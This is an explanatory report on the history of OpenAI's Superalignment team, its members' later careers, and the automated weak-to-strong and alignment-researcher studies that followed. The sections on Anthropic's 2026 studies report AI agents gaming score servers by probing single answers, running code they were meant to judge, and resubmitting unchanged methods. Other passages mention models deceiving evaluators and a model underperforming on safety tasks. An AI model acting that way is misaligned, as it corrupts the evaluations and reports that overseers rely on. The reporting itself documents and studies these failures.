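# Where OpenAI's Superalignment team went after it was dissolved in May 2024

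## What was the Superalignment team, and who left it when?

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI that worked from July 2023 to May 2024 on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend.) The team had about 25 members when both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it within days.

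### The problem and the plan

Much of a chatbot's usefulness comes from training on people's judgments of its answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score a model's behaviour, and training strengthens what they scored highly and weakens what they scored poorly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Superalignment team, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the model was answering questions about it honestly. Training on that reviewer's scores would still change the model, but nobody could be sure the change was an improvement.

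The team took on the hardest version of this problem, which was steering superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever conceded that they had no solution for steering such a system, though they thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical challenges. A footnote added a stricter requirement, that the solution include evidence and arguments that convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem is solved.

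The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Soon after the launch, Leike told Filan in a podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team would hand over its work task by task, while people concentrated on whatever the AI could not yet do. Leike wanted AI to eventually do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The plan is appealing because a researcher who has to do only one task in a hundred can get through roughly a hundred times as much research.

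Some of those tasks are ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing and running the code for an experiment. Leike expected the whole industry to automate that work anyway. The team's job was to automate the tasks specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would most improve scalable oversight (methods that help people judge AI work too complex to check unaided).

An automated researcher is only useful if people can trust it, so most of the team's agenda concerned that first system. To train it, the team would use AI to help people evaluate AI, and would also study how a model extends what people taught it to tasks they cannot check. The weak-to-strong paper is part of this second line of research. To validate the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would stress-test its checks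 by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

Filan told Leike that an AI able to do creative research, plan towards a goal and think expertly about how AI systems go wrong already sounds dangerous, and asked what the team would have left to solve if it could align one. Leike answered that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical matter. Researchers could measure how good a model is at, say, copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps. He also thought the system could manage without long-run goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks and piece the results together. That might make it less capable, but it would not have to compete in a market. He expected the first automated researcher to work on aligning its own successor, which would take on harder problems, and so on.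 Leike granted that nobody knew what the final solution would look like.

Filan was not quite satisfied, with some reason, since even a small task like "look at these results and decide what to do next" seems to require knowing the big picture. Leike replied that the system's instructions could include the broader goals, and that people would judge whether its suggestions looked better than their own. This means the plan again depends on human judgement of research, at least in the early rounds.

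### The 20% pledge

To support the plan, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power, or "compute", it had secured by July 2023, over four years. In practice, compute means time on specialised chips. In May 2024, a few days after the team was dissolved, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

Kahn relied on about six people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their equity in OpenAI, or both. They said that the team got far less than 20% in the company's quarterly budgets, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew,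 Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

This is fairly good evidence of what the team received. The sources agreed, and Leike wrote under his own name that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear than Kahn's headline suggests. OpenAI had pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the team itself. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so compute spent elsewhere in the company could count toward the pledge. Leike made the same distinction in 2023, when he told Filan that the 20% was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

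One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to count the 20% of compute promised over four years. It might have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could refuse nearly every request in the first year and still keep its promise. A pledge that loose was little use to a team trying to plan experiments, and OpenAI dissolved the team, its chief bet, with more than three of the four years left. If other teams had been using a lot of compute on the problem, OpenAI could have said so when Kahn asked.

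Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the fight over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean the shortage began before the fight.

### The departures, November 2023 to summer 2024

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, according to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025). Staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and he left the board.

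Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, officially remained an employee for another six months before resigning. Kahn's sources said that he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it during those months, contradicting some reports that he was co-leading it remotely. They also said that he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share of compute.

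William Saunders, a researcher on the team, resigned early in 2024. Some commentary that May counted Saunders among those who had left "over the last week or so", but Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, placed the resignation earlier in the year.

In April OpenAI fired two more of the weak-to-strong paper's authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it was not clear what information. Woo and Palazzolo broke the story in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. Hemmadi (2024) reported on 12 April, in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment from The Logic, a Canadian news outlet.

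Aschenbrenner gave a different account on a podcast that June. It starts with an internal memo from some time before the firing, which described OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithmic secrets or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Aschenbrenner took these concerns to the board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, human resources then issued Aschenbrenner a formal warning, and at some point the company also asked about the team's loyalty.

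By this account, the "leak" was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). Aschenbrenner had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, and told the podcast that this was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that OpenAI disagreed with many of Aschenbrenner's claims about its security and his departure.

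Neither side disputes that Aschenbrenner sent a document outside the company, or that he had complained about security before that. They disagree about whether the document was sensitive, and whether he was fired for sharing it or for complaining. Someone could settle the first question by reading the document, but the second is much harder to settle from outside. A company can have a real ground for dismissing an employee and act on it more readily because the employee has annoyed the leadership.

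Aschenbrenner's account can't be assumed to apply to Izmailov, whose own account is missing from this report. Woo and Palazzolo described Izmailov as a researcher on reasoning who had also spent time on the safety team, so he may no longer have been working on superalignment when OpenAI fired him.

Sutskever announced his resignation on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike followed within hours with a two-word post, "I resigned". Hetzner quoted that post on Wednesday morning, although Kahn dates Leike's resignation to Friday 17 May, the day Leike publicly criticised the company.

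By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, telling the remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company, as Kahn reported. OpenAI described the change more mildly to Axios, saying in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team before its leaders resigned, and their resignations were at most part of the cause. More safety researchers left OpenAI over the summer.

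### Where the members went

No official list of the team's members has turned up. The founding announcement names only Sutskever, Leike and Aschenbrenner. The nearest substitute is the author list of the December 2023 weak-to-strong paper, which has twelve names. The table below adds Saunders. These thirteen people are not a random sample of the team, because the paper was the joint project of a single sub-team working on generalization. Five of them had left by the time of the dissolution. Even if the other eight were all still on the team, they would make up only about a third of its 25 or so members.

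Accounts conflict about what Collin Burns, the paper's first author, has done since. Hansen, in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, cites Burns's LinkedIn profile as showing that he had worked at Anthropic, a rival AI company, since December 2024. The dblp bibliography *Collin Burns* lists a June 2025 paper he wrote with Leike and others.

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Burns to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's hub for testing the most advanced AI models. The timing was awkward because Burns came from Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and which the defence secretary had declared a supply chain risk. Hansen, citing the Washington Post, wrote that Burns was asked to resign as director after the White House realised where he had worked. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out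 in a year* describes him as the center's previous director, pushed out after four days. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, for the job. An earlier version of Mitchell's article said that Burns would leave CAISI, and a note at the end marks the change.

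So it is unclear whether Burns ever formally held the post, though by every account it ended almost immediately. Searches found no later job. As of July 2026, Burns's web page listed papers and a former Rubik's Cube world record, but no employer.

In the table, "not checked" is not evidence that a person stayed at OpenAI or left. "Not established" means that a search found no answer.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Next employer | Latest known post |
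|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | by December 2024 | Anthropic | picked to direct CAISI in April 2026, out within days; later post not established |
| Pavel Izmailov | April 2024, fired | not checked | not checked |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024, fired | Situational Awareness LP, his own hedge fund | the same, as of October 2025 (Goldman) |
| Jan Leike | May 2024, resigned | Anthropic | Anthropic |
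| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024, resigned | Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded | Safe Superintelligence |
| William Saunders | early 2024, resigned | not checked | not checked |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar, Jeff Wu | not checked | not checked | not checked |

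## What happened to the team's research at Anthropic and at OpenAI?

The weak-to-strong paper reports the team's best-known experiment. That line of research continued at Anthropic, where AI agents were working on the same problem by 2026. OpenAI also kept publishing alignment research, though on somewhat different questions.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence. Burns and colleagues therefore let a small model stand in for the people and a large model stand in for the superintelligence. The experiment goes like this:

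1. Train the small model on a task, using correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Train the large model on those flawed labels, then test it against the correct answers.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The large model in step 3 will usually land somewhere between its supervisor and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues measured how far it got with a number they called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

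PGR = (score with weak labels − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model gets 75% after training on the weak labels. The large model has recovered 15 of the 30 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

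The result can be well above 0, even though the training pushes the large model to copy its supervisor's mistakes, because the large model has already learned a lot from its original training text. If it can write complicated code, it probably also contains the information needed to tell whether code does what the user asked. In that case the weak labels only have to bring out an existing ability.

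The 2023 results were mixed. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a "confidence loss", an extra training term that favours confident answers even where they contradict the weak labels. The methods did poorly on reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. This matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on those predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that this standard method would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

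They also warned that their setup might be too easy. People wrote GPT-4's training text, so the model had already seen human-level performance on tasks like these, whereas a superintelligence may have no superhuman examples to learn from. A superintelligence will also probably be good at predicting what people would say, so it could be more likely to copy its supervisors' errors than GPT-4 was to copy a much smaller model's.

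### The move to Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024. He announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission" there with a new team, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. The team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research (using AI systems to do the work of alignment researchers). Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to his old one. On his web page, Leike describes himself as co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team and says his research there aims to align an automated alignment researcher, which was the central goal of the 2023 plan at OpenAI.

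At least four of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper went on to work at Anthropic: Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed Kirchner, Burns and Jeff Wu among the people who had left OpenAI by August 2024.

### Setting AI agents to work on the team's own problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study that combined two of Leike's three lines of work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked whether AI agents could find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Leike and Kirchner are among the five authors.

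The weak teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was one with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task close to the reward modelling that had gone badly in 2023. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own sandbox for running experiments and access to a shared forum for findings, a store for code, and a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The agents thought up methods, wrote the code, ran the training and decided what to try next. After five days, or 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

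One method first trained the student only on the half of the examples where the weak teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a slower rate, and scored 0.68. Another checked how well the weak labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples, discarded the half that fitted worst, and scored 0.75. The researchers said that several successful methods came from directions they had expected to fail.

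The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed workflow made the agents perform worse because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea in a smaller experiment.

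The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 overstates how much better the agents were at research. The two people spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also ask the server for a score as often as they liked, which let them pick whatever happened to do well on that test. Some agents worked out correct answers by changing their answer to a single test question, resubmitting, and seeing how the score changed. On a coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic said it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

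A better test is whether a method works on tasks the agents were not trying to improve. The researchers tried the two best methods on new datasets, changing only the settings. The top method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. So at least one of the agents' ideas worked beyond a single dataset.

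The attempt to use the agents' work on a commercial model failed. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to tell from noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then corrects the labels using the strong model's own guesses. On the production data, the signal from those guesses was too weak to correct much. The researchers suspected that they had drawn out the guesses badly, and they tried only one way of doing it. It is unclear whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

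### From one problem to ten

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, this time without Leike as an author. They gave agents ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that raised the small model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents were not allowed to train the small model to imitate a stronger one, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

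The top method for each fault beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers covered, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was inflated by luck because it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The model cost about $4 an hour to use, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

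More surprisingly, human ideas did not help the agents. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although different starting directions had helped a lot in April. The two studies used different tasks and different versions of Claude, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

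One of the August experiments came close to the plan Leike had described in 2023, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

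That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was training, and that model had already received some alignment training. The audit also covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was meant to reduce. The result provides little evidence about supervisors that are much less capable than the models they train, the case that worried the Superalignment team.

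Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the model that confirmed the suspected cases, so the figure could miss any cheating that Claude is bad at recognising. Chen and colleagues warned that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more score-driven researcher might try harder.

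### Research without a score

In both studies the agents tried to raise a numerical score, which much of alignment research lacks. On the day Anthropic published the April study, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research "requires research taste when evaluating". He said this was why his team had the agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, since progress there might let agents take on vaguer problems, where people can give only weak guidance.

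AI models do not yet seem to have much of that taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals in which experienced researchers clearly preferred one proposal, and asked models to choose the better one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

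People are not very reliable judges of proposals either. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised it to 77% by having them talk through their disagreements, then keeping only confident judgments and pairs with a wide gap in score. This filtering makes the models' results look worse, because they struggled with the cases that people found clearest. The low initial agreement is also a problem for any plan in which people check the agents' judgment.

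In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning superintelligence "is an unsolved problem" but increasingly looked solvable, and that he had never been more optimistic. He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were gaming tests and deceiving evaluators. Anthropic's automated audits then showed a large improvement between the models it released in May and those from November, which fairly simple changes to training had produced.

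He admitted that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult work with no clear measure of success, despite spending much of 2025 on them. But he did not think this had to block automated alignment research. Researchers already have measures for several parts of the field, including PGR. Agents can also make up for poor taste by trying many things and repeating the promising results. Decisions that need taste take up only a small fraction of his colleagues' research time, so automating the engineering alone would let them do far more.

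Leike also kept the central idea of the 2023 plan, that people only need to align a model about as good as they are at alignment research. He argued that they could understand such a model's work because it would be at a human level in their own field.

This is a better answer to the worry that automated research will be slow than to the worry that it will be wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even agents that are not sabotaging anything could produce research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither they nor the people checking it notice. The developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. One reason to expect such errors, raised in a reader's comment under Leike's essay, is that scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they make different ones, while a thousand copies of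 one model may all make the same mistake.

The April study gives some support to both sides. The researchers could understand the agents' methods in much less time than they would have needed to invent them. But they did not foresee how the agents would game the score, even though they had designed the problem and knew it well.

### Did the move just strengthen another competitor?

After OpenAI fired Izmailov in April 2024, he joined Anthropic. There he contributed to the reasoning and coding model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to his speaker biography for *Keynote 6* (2025), and to Claude 4, according to his web page. He became an assistant professor at New York University in autumn 2025, and his page still lists him as a researcher at Anthropic. He lists alignment among his interests, but the models he helped build are commercial products.

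Critics of Anthropic say that safety-minded researchers who go there help one more company race towards the systems they fear. Even alignment research can have this effect, because a model that does what its users want is a better product. Leike's work at OpenAI, for example, contributed to ChatGPT. Some of the criticism has come from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned that September. Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger had called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about what would come later.

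Anthropic's defenders reply that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals have to match its safety practices to compete for customers and staff. Leike's move is a small example of the competition for staff. Some evidence fits the rest of the argument. In his January essay, Leike wrote that OpenAI's and Google's models had become more aligned around the same time as Anthropic's, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI and Google had their own reasons to fix models that lied to users, so this does not show that Anthropic's example caused the change.

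The defenders have a stronger case on access. Outsiders could not have trained an unreleased version of Opus 4.8, as the August study did, or tried a method on Anthropic's production system. Whether that access is worth the added competition depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Mowshowitz (2026) argued roughly this in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problem, but things look grim for everyone if the problem goes well beyond them.

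### What continued at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who still had friends at the company, told Goldman that some of the team members OpenAI reassigned kept doing similar work. He also estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were left by August 2024. That estimate includes people outside the Superalignment team, so we cannot work out from it how many of the team's members stayed.

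Bowen Baker, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, was among those who stayed at OpenAI. He co-wrote *Monitoring monitorability* (2025), an OpenAI paper on how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggested using tests of this kind to train automated researchers whose cheating would be easier to catch, so the work at OpenAI may help the old team's plan at Anthropic.

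*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists other OpenAI papers. One line of work, deliberative alignment, trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, and a later paper tested whether this stops them from scheming. Another paper traced broad misbehaviour to particular features inside a model. The 2023 plan had included looking for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internal workings, so parts of the agenda survived at OpenAI. But these papers deal more with faults that researchers can already observe than with supervising a model much smarter than its supervisors.

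OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so despite its name it was not much of a successor to Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson said that the others were doing similar work in their new roles but could not say exactly where they had gone.

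Automated alignment research depends on models doing the research as well as they can. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

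## What did former members say about OpenAI, and how were the departures read?

Leike explained his resignation on X on Friday 17 May 2024, the day after he left OpenAI. He wrote that he and the leadership had disagreed about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had "finally reached a breaking point". *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces the whole thread and the replies.

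Leike's complaint went well beyond his own team. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and societal impact as well as superalignment. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been short of compute. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line that Goldman and Kahn (2024) drew on for their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He named nobody, and he urged his former colleagues to change the culture from inside, so he presumably thought they still could.

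Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". On Saturday, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a longer post that he and Altman both signed. They wrote that OpenAI had warned the world about AGI early, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and had adopted a Preparedness Framework to organise its safety work. They also said they were willing to delay releases that did not meet their safety bar. Mowshowitz found nothing new in the post, and it did not address the compute shortage or the end of the team. It listed scalable oversight among the hard problems ahead, even though OpenAI had just broken up the team responsible for it. OpenAI's explanation, given to Axios, was that it was integrating the work into its research teams.

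Sutskever had been much more positive three days before Leike's thread, saying he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This is hard to take at face value, because he had voted to fire Altman six months earlier. In May 2026 Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He may have changed his mind between the firing and his farewell, or he may just have been polite, which people leaving OpenAI at the time also had a financial reason to be.

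### The non-disparagement agreements

On the day of Leike's thread, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, explains that many OpenAI employees earned more in "profit participation units" than in salary, and could sell the units only at events the company hosted. The papers they signed on joining said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past matters, so hardly anyone gave the line much thought. But the document OpenAI gave departing employees also banned them from criticizing the company, even based on public information, and from revealing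 that the agreement existed. Signing did not entirely remove the pressure, because OpenAI could still exclude former employees from the sales.

Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. But a person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused, so OpenAI had had little occasion to carry out the threat. Altman's claim not to have known came into doubt on 22 May, when leaked documents showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, as Gizmodo reported. He may have signed without reading every clause, though this one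 could cost an employee millions of dollars.

The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says that the company released a majority of past employees from the non-disparagement clause. OpenAI told CNBC, in a statement quoted by Quartz, that the release did not apply to agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

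Silence from people who left before late May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content. When Saunders announced his resignation and someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". That is the answer to expect from someone bound by such an agreement, but it does not prove he had signed one.

Former staff still had the ordinary duty to keep trade secrets, and few critics objected to it. Rob Bensinger, one of the commentators Mowshowitz cites, thought a company building AGI should guard its technical knowledge very tightly, but he objected to a contract that let former staff praise the company and forbade them to criticise it.

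### Saunders and the right-to-warn letter

Saunders had worked at OpenAI since 2021. On the forum LessWrong, where he writes as William_S, he says he helped develop a method for using language models to find mistakes in other models' work, and then managed four people who studied what goes on inside a model. He says he resigned on 15 February 2024. He later said on a podcast that he "didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

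On 4 June 2024 Saunders and twelve others published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Saunders is the only named signer in this report's table of team members, so the letter is better read as a protest by OpenAI staff in general than as the view of the Superalignment team.

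The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
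4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

They thought ordinary whistleblower law would not help them because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who believed that a company was about to release a dangerous model might have no illegal act to report.

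The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. It would let employees go public when no adequate internal process exists, but the signers didn't specify who decides what is adequate. A company could reasonably fear that people would leak first and argue about adequacy afterwards. The signers did try to limit this risk by accepting that staff should first use a proper anonymous channel once the company had one, and that nobody should reveal more than necessary. A company that built a channel its staff trusted would therefore have much less to fear.

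OpenAI responded to its critics in general terms that summer. It told Goldman in August that it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. The statement did not commit the company to any of the four requests, although it had partly met the first by dropping the non-disparagement clause twelve days before the letter came out.

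### The Senate testimony

Saunders gave more detail in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), which he presented on 17 September to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

He thought it "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, by September 2027, though he said significant gaps remained. His main evidence was OpenAI's o1, announced a few days earlier. He had spent years in high school training for an international computer science competition, and he said OpenAI's systems had just gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own. He also said o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. He acknowledged that OpenAI had pioneered some of the tests for such abilities, but said it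 had repeatedly put release ahead of rigorous testing.

Saunders's most specific charge was that OpenAI had poor internal security. He said that for long periods while he worked there, he or hundreds of other engineers could have used vulnerabilities to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Aschenbrenner had complained mainly about foreign theft, whereas Saunders described how easily an insider could have stolen the systems. The two accounts partly support each other, though both critics had belonged to the same team.

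Saunders said that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He is the second named source, after Leike, for the shortage that Kahn's anonymous sources described. However, he left three months before the team was dissolved, so he did not see its final months from inside.

He asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. He also wanted outside testing of models before and after release, with the results shared. He backed the independent oversight body and transparency rules in a framework that senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed.

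METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Saunders as former technical staff on its page *William Saunders*. The page gives no dates, but it describes OpenAI as where he had most recently worked, so he probably joined METR after leaving OpenAI. It is unclear where he works now.

### What followed in law

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan soon wrote to Altman, citing the New York Times report of 4 June in which OpenAI insiders warned of a "reckless" race. The citation shows that the warnings influenced the letter, but not that they had any wider effect.

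Influence on legislation is harder to show. In August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Scott Wiener, a California state senator, that OpenAI's complaints about his AI safety bill, SB 1047, "do not seem in good faith". The bill included whistleblower protections, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and also included whistleblower protections. Wiener had heard from Saunders, but the letter is only weak evidence that Saunders shaped SB 53, because it concerned an earlier bill that already contained such protections.

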